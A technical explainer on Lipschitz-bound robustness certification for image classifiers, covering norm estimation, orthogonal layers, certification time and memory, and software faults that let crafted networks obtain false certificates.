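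The same number of multiplications can give a tighter bound if a polynomial p(MᵀM), rather than a plain power of MᵀM, is applied to the starting vector v. The resulting vector has length at least |c₁| · |p(σ₁²)|. If p stays small over the range of the squared singular values but rises steeply beyond it, a value of σ₁² much above that range would make the vector far longer than observed, unless c₁ were extremely small. *Probabilistic Upper Bounds for the Matrix Two-Norm* (Hochstenbach, 2013) takes such polynomials from a version of the Lanczos method, which adapts them to the matrix as it runs. The user chooses the probability with which the upper bound must hold. The same run also gives a guaranteed lower bound, so the two bounds form an interval that contains the norm with the chosen probability.

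The fastest-rising polynomial of degree 100 would reduce the 9% excess after 100 iterations to about 0.4% if its range ended exactly at σ₁². In a real run, σ₁ is not known in advance and has to be estimated.

Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues (2025) propose the Counterbalance estimator in *On the upper bounds for the matrix spectral norm*. The estimator also uses only matrix-vector products, and it limits the probability of an underestimate. They report much tighter upper bounds than the power method gives, especially for matrices whose singular values fall off quickly.

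These methods suit convolutional layers in particular, because they can run the layer with its actual padding and stride.

### Layers with a norm of at most 1 by construction

Using only weight matrices whose norm cannot exceed 1 also removes the need to estimate the norm. The usual choice is an orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I and so preserves the length of every vector. All its singular values are 1, so the layer product of a stack of orthogonal matrices is exactly 1. This product also avoids the looseness that arises when layers stretch different directions, because orthogonal matrices don't stretch any vector.

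Brau and colleagues classify such designs by whether they enforce the constraint in the training loss, the formula for the weights or the optimizer. A term in the loss can penalize the distance between WᵀW and I, as Cisse and colleagues did in their Parseval networks (2017). This brings the weights close to orthogonal but does not guarantee exact orthogonality, so the trained layer may have a norm slightly above 1.

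A formula for the weights can enforce the constraint exactly. The Cayley transform, for instance, takes any square matrix θ of trainable numbers, forms A = θ − θᵀ and sets

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Transposing A changes its sign, so Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). The factors commute and cancel in the product WᵀW, which leaves I. Training can therefore change θ freely while W stays orthogonal. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), W is a rotation by 90 degrees.

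The AOL layer of Prach and Lampert (2022) guarantees a norm of at most 1 without requiring orthogonality. It divides each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), these sums are 2 and 3. Dividing the columns by √2 and √3 lowers the norm from 1.618 to exactly 1.

To see why this works in general, let D be the diagonal matrix of the sums. Each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so ‖θx‖² ≤ xᵀDx for every x. Dividing the columns of θ by the square roots of the sums gives W, which therefore satisfies ‖Wx‖² ≤ ‖x‖².

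For convolutions with circular padding, the same formulas apply to the small matrix at each frequency. The resulting kernel is generally as large as the image, so the layer has to apply it through Fourier transforms, even after training.

Some layers treated as having norm 1 by construction, such as spectrally normalized layers and the CPL layer of Meunier and colleagues (2022), still depend on an estimate of their weights' norm. A certificate that relies on these layers is valid only if that estimate has converged or is a guaranteed upper bound.

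### LipNeXt and current certified accuracy

LipNeXt enforces the constraint in the optimizer. Hu and colleagues start with orthogonal matrices and multiply each one by a small rotation at every training step, which keeps it orthogonal. Computing the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation, so for small steps they use only the first terms of its series, for example I + Δ + Δ²/2, where Δ is the update and its transpose is −Δ.

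This shortcut introduces a small error. In two dimensions, a rotation by 0.03 radians computed from those three terms lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million, so ten thousand such steps would raise the norm by 0.1%. To keep the error from accumulating across epochs, Hu and colleagues end each epoch by replacing every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, using a singular value decomposition.

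Instead of using ordinary convolutions, the network combines information from neighboring pixels by shifting some channels of the image by one pixel, with circular padding. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with circular padding and a stride of 1 preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. The activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is also 1.

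The table shows results for LipNeXt. The generated images are additional training images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Test set | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | VRA at 36/255 | VRA at 72/255 | VRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
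| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | no | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The ImageNet network that reached 41.2% at 36/255 has two billion parameters. A second network of the same size, trained for larger changes, reached 22.4% at ε = 1, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier, much smaller network.

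Fixing the norms in advance does not alone explain these results. Hu and colleagues list seven other designs trained on CIFAR-10 with generated images, each with 59 to 83 million parameters. The VRA of these designs at 36/255 ranges from 76.4% to 78.3%. The one that controls its Lipschitz constant through a term in the loss reaches 78.1%, higher than four of the six that fix it by construction. LipNeXt reaches 81.7% with a network at least six times as large as any of the seven. Without generated images, a LipNeXt network of 64 million parameters reached 71.2%, only 0.6 points above the best earlier design of similar size.

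A larger network can also do better at one radius and worse at another. Without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised VRA on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 73.2% at 36/255, but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. A network of AOL layers reached 49.0% at 108/255, more than either, although its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

Orthogonal weights make large networks easier to train. LiResNet, which estimates its norms by power iteration during training, occasionally overflowed on ImageNet in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves time and memory, so Hu and colleagues had to train it with 32-bit numbers. LipNeXt, which uses orthogonal weights, trained stably in bfloat16.

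But low precision raises the question of whether the finished weights are still orthogonal, and Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. One matrix product is enough to check a layer, because

‖W‖² ≤ 1 + ‖WᵀW − I‖_F.

For example, if the Frobenius norm on the right is 0.001, the layer's norm is at most 1.0005. For a nearly orthogonal matrix, this is a better test than Gram iteration, which converges slowly when all the singular values are almost equal.

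## Computing the bound once and certifying each new input

The Lipschitz bound depends only on the network's weights, which stay fixed after training, so one long computation gives a bound that works for every later input. This is why Leino and colleagues can require the power method to run to convergence at test time and still say that certifying a new input takes almost no extra work.

### What the certifier stores

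The certifier stores the margin Lipschitz constants K_ij = P‖w_j − w_i‖, where P is the product of the norms of all layers before the last. Since K_ij = K_ji, ten classes need only 45 constants. A thousand classes need 499,500, still far fewer than the two billion parameters of the largest LipNeXt. To save space, the certifier can store only P and compute the row differences for the predicted class as needed.

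Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's *gloro* library for GloRo Nets has a command that runs the power method to convergence and stores the resulting constants in the model as fixed numbers. The frozen model predicts faster but cannot be trained further.

### What each input needs

The network processes a new input once, as it would for any prediction. The certifier then takes the highest score f_j and checks, for each competing class i, that f_j − f_i is greater than εK_ij. If ε never changes, the certifier can also store the products εK_ij, which leaves one subtraction and one comparison per competing class. With ten classes, that is nine subtractions and nine comparisons, whereas the first layer of the CIFAR-10 GloRo Net alone takes almost 900,000 multiplications.

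Tobler and colleagues counted the operations in their verified certifier, which multiplies by ε each time. For m classes, it needs fewer than 2m reads from memory, 5m comparisons, and m each of negations, subtractions and multiplications. The count does not depend on the size of the network.

The check uses the scores but not the input. Tobler and colleagues proved that their certifier's answer holds for every input that could have produced the given scores, so the certifier can run as a separate program that never receives the input. A check based on a local bound also needs the input, because the bound depends on where the input lies.

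### Any radius from the same table

The constants K_ij do not depend on ε, so the same table works for every radius. The certifier can also compute an input's certified radius once and compare any ε with it. One pass over a test set therefore gives the VRA at every radius.

In *gloro*, a user can change ε on a finished model. This does not change the weights, so a network trained for a small ε may have margins too narrow to certify predictions at a large one.

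A local bound applies only within the ball used to compute it. For example, the toy network's local constant at (−1, 0) is 0 in the ball of radius 1 but 3 in the ball of radius 1.2, which includes points where the ReLU is active. Checking a larger radius therefore requires a new local bound.

### When the stored bound becomes invalid

The table is valid only for the network it came from. Tobler and colleagues' theorem about their check assumes that every entry is a true bound for the network in use. If someone changes the network and keeps the old table, the check may issue false certificates.

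Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, changes the weights. Suppose it changes the toy network's first layer from diag(3, 2) to diag(3.1, 2). The margin at (1, 0) rises to 0.39, and the check with the old K of 3 certifies the prediction at ε = 0.128, even though a perturbation of size 0.126 can now change it. The check fails with the correct K of 3.1.

Pruning removes weights to make a network smaller. Removing whole neurons deletes rows and columns, which never increases a spectral norm, so the old bound stays valid. Removing individual weights, however, can increase the norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has norm 1.414, but replacing the −1 with zero raises it to 1.618.

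Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, which changes them slightly. If every weight in a 128-by-128 matrix moves by up to 0.005, the norm can rise by as much as 0.64. The actual rise is usually much smaller, but finding it requires recomputing the norm.

Some changes leave the weight matrices alone and still invalidate the bound:

- **Normalization statistics.** A batch normalization channel with γ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has a factor of 10. If someone recomputes σ on new data and gets 0.08, the factor becomes 12.5. If the layer runs in training mode, σ depends on the other inputs in the batch and no stored value applies.
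- **Preprocessing.** Many programs divide pixel values by a standard deviation before passing them to the network. Dividing by 0.25 makes every change four times larger, so a certified radius of 0.4 at the network's input covers only 0.1 in the original pixel values.
- **Image size.** Some convolutional networks accept images of any size, but a convolution's norm can grow with the image. The kernel (1, 1) without padding has norm 1.848 on four numbers and 1.962 on eight.

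Changing only the biases does not affect the table, as Murray notes, at least in exact arithmetic.

A certifier can guard against an outdated table by storing a cryptographic hash of the weights and settings with the table. It should then not certify any input if the hash of the network in use is different.

### Certification times in 2021

Leino and colleagues timed four methods on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 36/255. All four used networks with six convolutional and two dense layers.

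| Method | Time for the test set | Time per image | VRA | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo Net | 0.4 s | 0.04 ms | 58.4% | deterministic |
| BCP | 5.8 s | 0.58 ms | 51.3% | deterministic |
| KW | 2,515.6 s | 252 ms | 50.9% | deterministic |
| Randomized smoothing | 36,845.5 s | 3.7 s | 64.2% | probabilistic |

The times per image are averages over batches that a graphics card processed in parallel, so an image processed alone would take longer. KW ran on a different card from the others because of software compatibility, but that is unlikely to explain much of the more than 6,000-fold gap.

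The GloRo Net needs one forward pass per image. BCP, or box constrained propagation, also follows two regions through the network, each containing every value that the layers could produce for inputs in the ε-ball (Huang and colleagues). One region is a ball whose radius comes from the global layer norms, and the other is a box that gives a range for every neuron. BCP then finds the worst scores in the overlap of the two. Because the box is different for each image, BCP has to carry a new one through all the layers each time. This takes only a few times as much arithmetic as a prediction, which fits BCP's running time of only about 14 times the GloRo Net's.

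KW, Wong and Kolter's method, replaces each ReLU that could be on or off within the ball with looser linear constraints, which turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. It then gets a valid lower bound on the margin from the dual problem, which has the form of another network running backwards, without solving the program exactly. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), an input gets a certificate only if this bound rules out every competing class. The bound also requires a range for every hidden neuron, which the method computes layer by layer with similar backward passes.

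Randomized smoothing returns the most common class among its noisy copies of the image. Its time in the table is about 92,000 times the GloRo Net's, which is consistent with the maximum of 100,000 copies per image.

The method needs so many copies because the certified radius depends on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get the winning class, and a sample only estimates that share. Suppose every copy in the sample gets the same class and the user accepts an error rate of 0.1%. With 1,000 copies, the user can conclude that the true share is at least 99.3%, which certifies a radius of about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound rises to 99.993% and the radius to about 3.8 standard deviations. Using a hundred times as many copies therefore increases the largest possible radius by about half.

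The guarantee is probabilistic because an unlucky sample can overstate the share. At an error rate of 0.1%, up to about ten of 10,000 certificates could be false on average. Brau and colleagues name the probabilistic guarantee and the computing time as the two main drawbacks of smoothing. Its advantages are that it achieved a higher VRA than the GloRo Net in this test and that it works with any classifier, including one whose Lipschitz constant is unknown.

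### The one-time cost in 2025 and 2026

The certifier of Tobler and colleagues does nearly all its work in the one-time computation. Bounding the layer norms took 17 minutes for their MNIST network, about 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST and just over 19 hours for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 took much longer because its inputs are larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and a Fashion MNIST image has 784, and the arithmetic in Gram iteration grows with the cube of that number, so CIFAR-10 should take about 60 times as long as Fashion MNIST, or about 20 hours.

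After that, the certifier takes about 8 milliseconds per output, whatever the size of the network. That time includes reading and printing text but not the forward pass, since a separate program computes the scores.

Murray's certifier reduced the one-time computation for the same CIFAR-10 network to 19.5 seconds. It does the large matrix products in ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic instead of exact fractions, and adds a proven allowance for rounding. Because a matrix and its transpose have the same norm, it can also run Gram iteration on the first layer's 512-by-3,072 matrix using 512-by-512 products instead of 3,072-by-3,072 ones. Murray reports that this alone cut the time for that layer from minutes to seconds. The norms agree with the exact-fraction bounds to about ten digits.

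Murray compared the time per input with that of GPUPoly, a version of the DeepPoly verifier for graphics cards, modified to allow for some of the network's rounding errors.

| Network | Classes | Norms, once | Murray's standard mode, per input | GPUPoly, per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 5.5 s | 1.95 ms | 92 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 10 | 10.3 s | 3.82 ms | 204 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 19.5 s | 5.68 ms | 172 ms |
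| EMNIST-ByClass | 62 | 18.4 s | 3.52 ms | 142 ms |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 47 | 90.8 s | 7.65 ms | 547 ms |
| HIGGS-1024 | 2 | 192.4 s | 4.06 ms | – |

EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS contains measurements from simulated particle collisions. GPUPoly had the advantage in hardware, since it ran on a data-center graphics card and Murray's certifier ran on a laptop processor. It also had the advantage of a smaller region to cover. The number of classes has little effect on Murray's times. The network with 62 classes took less time per input than the one with two.

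These times are far longer than the GloRo Net's 0.04 ms, which was measured with large batches on a graphics card. Murray's certifier runs on a laptop and does more work for each input, including exact arithmetic and an allowance for rounding in the network.

The 19.5 seconds spent computing the bound matter less as the number of inputs grows. Averaged over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they add about 2 ms per image. Over a million inputs, they add about 0.02 ms each. GPUPoly doesn't need this one-time computation but takes about 166 ms longer per input, so Murray's method takes less time in total beyond about 120 inputs.

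Tobler and colleagues' computation took 19 hours, which adds almost 7 seconds per input when spread over 10,000 inputs and about 69 ms when spread over a million. GPUPoly takes 172 ms per input, so their method would need more than 400,000 inputs to take less time overall. The computation must also be repeated whenever the weights change. A company that fine-tunes its network daily could easily repeat a 20-second computation, but a 19-hour one would leave only about five hours a day to use the result.

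### What a stored bound leaves out

A stored bound cannot use anything specific to the input. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which certifies networks that assign a class to every pixel, explains why. A network with Lipschitz constant L maps the ε-ball around an input into a ball of radius Lε around its output. The certificate covers every point in that output ball, including some that the network may not produce from any input in the ε-ball, but the method adds almost no computation.

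This is why the stored bound cannot certify the toy network's prediction at (−1, 0) for ε = 1, even though the prediction is stable and a local bound can certify it.

### A slower check for the inputs that fail

Leino and colleagues suggest trying the stored global bound first and running a slower method only if the bound fails to certify the input. *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness* (Mangal and Păsăreanu, 2022) adds a search for a counterexample before the slower method. If the search finds a nearby input with a different prediction, the original prediction is unstable and no further check can certify it. The last step is an exact check that settles every remaining case, though the system rarely needed it in two case studies.

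Huang and colleagues measured how much work such a sequence saves when it uses their local bound. On a CIFAR-10 network, the global bound certified 51.0% of the test images. Another 35.2% were misclassified from the start or changed class under attack. Only the remaining 13.8% needed the local bound, which certified about a quarter of them and raised VRA to 54.3%.

Those shares come from a test with known labels. In use, the labels are unknown, so the certifier may also have to compute the slow local bound for predictions that are stable but incorrect. The network misclassified 29.3% of the test images, so the share that needs the local bound could be as high as 43.1%.

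The local bound takes more time because deleting rows and columns gives each input different matrices, whose norms must be estimated separately. For one layer, the power method needed an average of 137 iterations per input. The power method also approaches each norm from below, so stopping too early on any input can make its bound too small. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) is a possible alternative. It computes local bounds that are proven never to be too small, and reports large speedups over earlier methods.

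The average time a fallback adds depends on how often the fast check fails. The stored bounds of Tobler and colleagues certified 95.7% of MNIST images and 46.1% of CIFAR-10 images. If the slow check took as long as GPUPoly, using it for the remaining images would add an average of about 4 ms per image on MNIST and 93 ms on CIFAR-10. A system with a deadline still has to allow time for the slow check on any input, since an attacker could send inputs that fail the fast one.

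The fallback must also check the same network. If a second network instead supplies the prediction whenever the first cannot certify its own, the combined certificate can be false even if every network's own certifier is sound, as Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* builds such sequences of networks by training each new one on the examples that the earlier ones failed to certify.

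In a one-dimensional example with ε = 0.1, the first network predicts A below 0 and B above it, and the second predicts A below 1 and B above it. The input 0.05 is too close to the first network's boundary to be certified, so the system returns the second network's certified answer, A. At 0.12, only 0.07 away, the first network certifies B, so the system returns B. Each certificate is correct for its own network, but the system's prediction changes within ε of an input it certified.

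The problem also occurs in trained networks. Mangal and colleagues attacked published sequences for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found counterexamples for up to 88% of the images that a sequence had classified correctly and certified. One sequence with a reported VRA of 97% had only 11% accuracy under attack. They propose replacing the sequence with a weighted vote among the networks, and they prove that the vote's certification rule is sound.

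## The memory cost of a few iterations

Leino and colleagues estimate that computing the bound with a few iterations of the power method takes about as much extra memory as running the network on one image. Training already runs the network on hundreds of images at once, so the power method adds very little to the memory needed.

The iterations use little memory because each layer's vector v has the shape of one input to that layer, and u = Wv has the shape of one output. Neither grows with the batch size, since all images in the batch share the same weights and therefore the same bound.

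### Counting the values

The table gives the number of input and output values per image for each layer of 6C2F, the CIFAR-10 network that Leino and colleagues trained.

| Layer | Values in | Values out |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3,072 | 32,768 |
| Convolution 2 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Convolution 3, stride 2 | 32,768 | 8,192 |
| Convolution 4 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Convolution 5 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
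| Convolution 6, stride 2 | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Dense 1 | 4,096 | 512 |
| Dense 2 | 512 | 10 |

The image and the outputs of all eight layers contain 114,186 values in total. They occupy 0.46 MB as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take four bytes each.

The power method runs on the first seven layers. Their input-side vectors v have 113,664 entries in total and their output-side vectors u have 111,104, which takes 0.90 MB. Only the v's have to be kept from one training step to the next for the warm start. They take 0.45 MB, almost exactly the memory for one image. A program that handles the layers one after another can reuse the space for u.

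A batch of 512 images has 234 MB of these layer values, or activations. The 0.90 MB for the power method adds about 0.4%.

### When gradients pass through the iterations

Training computes gradients by working backwards through the calculation, using the values that went into each step. If the gradient passes through all the power iterations, the program has to store v and u for every iteration. Five iterations then take 4.5 MB, about 2% of the memory used by the batch's activations. Some programs also store each vector before scaling, which raises the total to about 6.8 MB.

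For k iterations and a batch of B images, the stored vectors take roughly 2k/B times as much memory as the activations. This is only about 2% for k = 5 and B = 512, but it can be much more with small batches. In *Compute the lipschitz of a deep network effectively*, a discussion on the PyTorch forum, a user posted a simplified program with 20 convolutional layers, ten iterations per step and a batch of 8 images. Its gradients pass through all ten iterations, so the stored vectors take about 105 MB, compared with 42 MB for the convolution outputs.

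Splitting a batch over several graphics cards has a similar effect, because each card normally keeps its own copy of the vectors but only its share of the images. With 512 images on eight cards, five stored iterations would add about 16% on each card.

The small vectors made the forum user's calculation slow, because one layer's vector gave the graphics card too little work at a time. Grouping layers of the same shape and running their power iterations together cut the program's running time by 40%.

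A program can avoid storing the iterations by treating the final v as a constant when it computes the gradient. The extra memory then stays at about 0.9 MB for any number of iterations. Once v has converged, this gives the same gradient as differentiating through the iterations. The converged v is the direction that W stretches most, so a small rotation of v changes the length of Wv only to second order. The gradient therefore does not depend on how v changes with the weights.

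Before power iteration converges, the gradient computed with v held constant differs from the one passed through the iterations. For example, the true norm of the toy layer diag(3, 2) rises at rate 1 with the first diagonal entry and does not depend on the second. After one iteration from (1, 1)/√2, holding v constant gives rates of 0.88 and 0.12, while passing the gradient through the iteration gives 1.04 and −0.13. Because the last rate is negative, training could lower the estimate by increasing the second entry, which slows the convergence of v and leaves the true norm at 3. Storing the iterations therefore does not clearly give a better gradient.

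According to the *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (Prach et al., 2024), gradients usually do not pass through the power method. The deel-lip library's *deel.lip.normalizers module* documentation describes a setting that lets users choose whether they do. Another setting controls memory swapping, which can move the loop's stored values from the graphics card to the computer's main memory.

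The documentation of the *gloro* library does not specify which version GloRo Nets use. The condition "with a small number of iterations" in the memory claim would make sense if the program stores every iteration, since otherwise the memory would not depend on the number. For the batch of 512, storing every iteration increases the extra memory only from about 0.4% to about 2% of the activations.

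### Memory after training

Certification needs no gradients, so each iteration can overwrite the previous one. The program can also process one layer at a time. The power method then needs two vectors of 32,768 entries, or 0.26 MB, for the largest layer of 6C2F, however many iterations it runs.

Once the program has computed the margin Lipschitz constants, it can discard the vectors from power iteration and keep only the constants. Certifying a new input then takes about as much memory as an ordinary prediction. This is less than training takes because the program can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. Prach and colleagues give the total as the memory for all the weights and the largest activation.

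Most layers whose norm is at most 1 by construction also need no more memory than this, because the program can compute their final weights once and store them. Layers that work in the Fourier domain are an exception. A layer the size of convolution 2 has a kernel of 9,216 weights, which takes 0.04 MB. With the Cayley transform, it would have to store a separate matrix for each frequency, or about 2.1 MB in total by Prach and colleagues' formula.

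### The measurements of 2021

Leino and colleagues measured the peak memory on the graphics card during training and divided it by the number of images in the batch. The table gives the results in megabytes per image.

| Test set | Standard training | GloRo, ReLU | GloRo, MinMax | BCP | KW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 12.6 | 20.2 |
| MNIST, ε = 1.58 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 12.6 | 84.0 |
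| CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 100.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 6.7 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 715.2 | – |

KW has no figure for Tiny-ImageNet because it needed too much memory to run.

On CIFAR-10, the MinMax GloRo Net used 1.1 MB more memory per image than standard training with ReLU, while the ReLU GloRo Net used 0.1 MB more. Most of the increase therefore comes from using MinMax instead of ReLU, not from the Lipschitz bound. One likely reason is that the gradient of ReLU can be computed from its output, which the next layer already stores. The gradient of MinMax also depends on which number in each pair was larger, and a simple implementation stores extra copies of the values to determine this.

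The 0.1 MB difference is too coarse to test the estimate for the power method. Storing five iterations would add about 0.02 MB per image at the ReLU network's batch size of 256, but the published figures are rounded to the nearest 0.1 MB, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.2 MB.

All these figures are well above the 0.46 MB that one image's activations take. Peak memory also includes gradients, temporary workspace for the convolutions, the weights and the optimizer state. Some of this memory does not depend on batch size, so dividing it by the number of images raises the per-image figure more for small batches. For example, a fixed 500 MB adds about 1 MB per image in a batch of 512 but 10 MB per image in a batch of 50.

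A large part of BCP's memory use appears to be fixed, since its figures are nearly the same for the first three rows, although the CIFAR-10 network has about 20 times as many activations as the smaller MNIST network. The ratio of 12.7 to 3.6 on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due more to the programs and batch sizes than to the two methods. The gap on Tiny-ImageNet, where BCP used almost 70 times as much memory as the MinMax GloRo Net, is harder to explain this way.

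The GloRo Nets also used different batch sizes, 512 images for MinMax and 256 for ReLU. This cannot explain why MinMax used more memory, since a larger batch spreads the fixed part of the memory over more images. Leino and colleagues ran standard training and the GloRo Nets in TensorFlow, but BCP and KW in PyTorch, which gives the programmer more control over memory.

They also measured memory during certification on CIFAR-10:

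| Method | Memory per image |
|---|---|
| GloRo Net, MinMax | 1.8 MB |
| GloRo Net, ReLU | 2.5 MB |
| BCP | 19.1 MB |
| Randomized smoothing | 19.8 MB |
| KW | 1,437.5 MB |

Here the ReLU network used more memory than the MinMax one, although it used less in training. Nothing in the method explains this, so differences of less than a megabyte may come from the set-up. Certification does not need gradient tracking, but Leino and colleagues left it on in PyTorch for BCP and KW because they could not turn it off in TensorFlow. A deployed version of either method could use less memory.

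### Why local bounds grow with the batch

A local bound applies to only one image, so a batch of 512 images needs 512 bounds, each with its own intermediate values. For 6C2F, the lower and upper limits in BCP's box take about 0.9 MB per image, or 455 MB for the batch.

In the local method of Huang and colleagues, each image has its own reduced matrices, so it needs its own v and u. If every layer of 6C2F kept its full size, these vectors would take up to 460 MB for a batch of 512, whereas the global bound needs 0.9 MB for the whole batch. Passing gradients through five iterations would raise the 460 MB to 2.3 GB.

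The warm start would also take about 22 GB of memory, because it saves one vector per layer for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Huang and colleagues found that starting from fresh random vectors instead saves memory but needs more power iterations during training to do about as well.

The extra memory also slows certification. A graphics card is fastest when it processes many images together, and a method that needs more memory per image has to use smaller batches. At 1.4 GB per image, a 24 GB card could certify only about 16 images at once with KW.

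### Gram iteration on a convolution

Unlike the power method, Gram iteration needs the layer's whole matrix. For convolution 2 of 6C2F, that matrix, A, is 32,768 by 32,768, and its 1.07 billion entries take 4.3 GB as 32-bit numbers. The product AᵀA needs another 4.3 GB, so the two matrices nearly fill a 10 GB graphics card before training stores any images.

Using the smaller of AᵀA and AAᵀ, as Murray's certifier does, reduces the product for the first layer of 6C2F to 3,072 by 3,072 entries, or 38 MB. The matrix for convolution 2 is square, so its two products are the same size.

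Storing only the nonzero entries saves memory for the first few iterations. At the start, each output of convolution 2 depends on a 3-by-3 patch of the image. The first product acts like a convolution with a 5-by-5 kernel, and the second like one with a 9-by-9 kernel. By the fifth iteration, the kernel is large enough to connect any two positions in the 32-by-32 image, and the matrix generally has no zeros left. AOL layers avoid this growth because their rescaling needs only the first product, which has 25,600 values, or 0.1 MB, for a layer of this size.

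With circular padding, a program can store the small Fourier matrices instead of the full matrix. Convolution 2 has 1,024 of them, each 32 × 32. Each entry is an eight-byte complex number, so the matrices take 8.4 MB in total, about 1/500 of the memory for the full matrix. Prach and colleagues note that the transform of real numbers is symmetric, so a program needs only about half of these matrices. Adding a row and a column of zeros to the image makes the bound valid for zero padding, and increases the number of matrices to 1,089 and the memory to 8.9 MB.

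This is still over 30 times the 0.26 MB that the power method needs for the same layer, but it does not grow with the batch and fits easily on a graphics card.

Dense layers do not have this problem, because the network stores their matrices in full anyway. The certifier of Tobler and colleagues handles only dense layers, and its largest Gram matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. That matrix would take 75 MB in 64-bit floating-point numbers, though the certifier's exact fractions need more. Tobler and colleagues suggest that a future version could handle convolutional networks by building on the work of Leino and colleagues and of Delattre and colleagues. For layers as large as convolution 2, that version would have to either verify the Fourier step as well or avoid the full matrix another way.

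## How rounding and coding errors break certificates

A certificate holds only if the theorem behind the check is right, the program computes K and applies the check correctly, and the network runs in the arithmetic the theorem assumes. The theorem has a short proof, and the known failures come from the program and the arithmetic. In 2025 Tobler and colleagues reported faults in the code Leino and colleagues published for GloRo Nets. In 2026 Murray obtained false certificates even from a certifier with a machine-checked proof.

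### A small constant in the power method

The power method divides v by its length at every iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the GloRo program adds 10⁻⁹ to the length first. This makes almost no difference unless the layer's weights are very small.

Tobler and colleagues demonstrate the fault on a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, so the layer's norm is also 10⁻⁵. One iteration multiplies v by the weight twice, which reduces its length from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰. The program should then divide v by 10⁻¹⁰ to restore its length to 1, but it divides by 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹, which leaves a length of about 0.09. Each further iteration makes v about ten times shorter. The program estimates the norm at 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, which is 5.7% too low.

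Shrinking v would do no harm if the program divided the length of Wv by the true length of v, because both shrink together. The published figure fits a program that adds the constant in this last division too. After four iterations v has length 9 × 10⁻⁵, and

10⁻⁵ × (9 × 10⁻⁵) / √((9 × 10⁻⁵)² + 10⁻⁹) ≈ 9.43 × 10⁻⁶.

If this reading is right, a fifth iteration would lower the estimate to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, so running the method longer would increase the error.

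The example network's second layer has weights 1 and −1, so K should be 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the program computes 1.89 × 10⁻⁵. The network predicts one class for negative inputs and the other for the rest. At input 1, its margin is 2 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a claimed radius of 1.06, but the prediction changes just beyond a distance of 1.

An attacker can make the error much larger. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The two changes cancel, so the true layer product stays essentially the same. But after enough rounds, the program's estimate of the shrunken layer's norm fell far below the true value. At ε = 1.58 the program reported a VRA of 98.42%, compared with 62.8% for the best GloRo Net of 2021. Attacks within that distance succeeded on 8,682 of the test points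 the program had certified, so at least 86% of its certificates were false.

Someone could post such a model online and claim that it is highly robust, and a user who checked the claim with the GloRo program would get the same false figure. The fault can also persist through robust training if an attacker chooses the initial weights.

### Tied scores and vanishing weights

Another fault is in the ⊥ score, which should be the largest value of f_i + εK_ij over the rivals i of the predicted class j. To exclude j, the program sets this value to minus infinity for every class whose score equals the top score, which also excludes any rival tied with j. If all the classes tie, the ⊥ score is minus infinity and the program certifies the prediction at every radius, even though the input may lie exactly on a decision boundary. If only the top two classes tie, the program still certifies the prediction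 when the other classes are far enough behind.

Exact ties are rare in ordinary data, but an attacker can search for them. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs that score zero for every class, and the program certified them for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those networks have no biases, so an input of all zeros produces such a tie without any search.

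Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which rounds them to a fixed number of significant binary digits. The 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 (about seven decimal digits), and float64 keeps 53. Numbers too close to zero are stored as zero. For a network with weights of about ±10⁻³⁸, the GloRo program computed K = 0 and certified every prediction at every radius.

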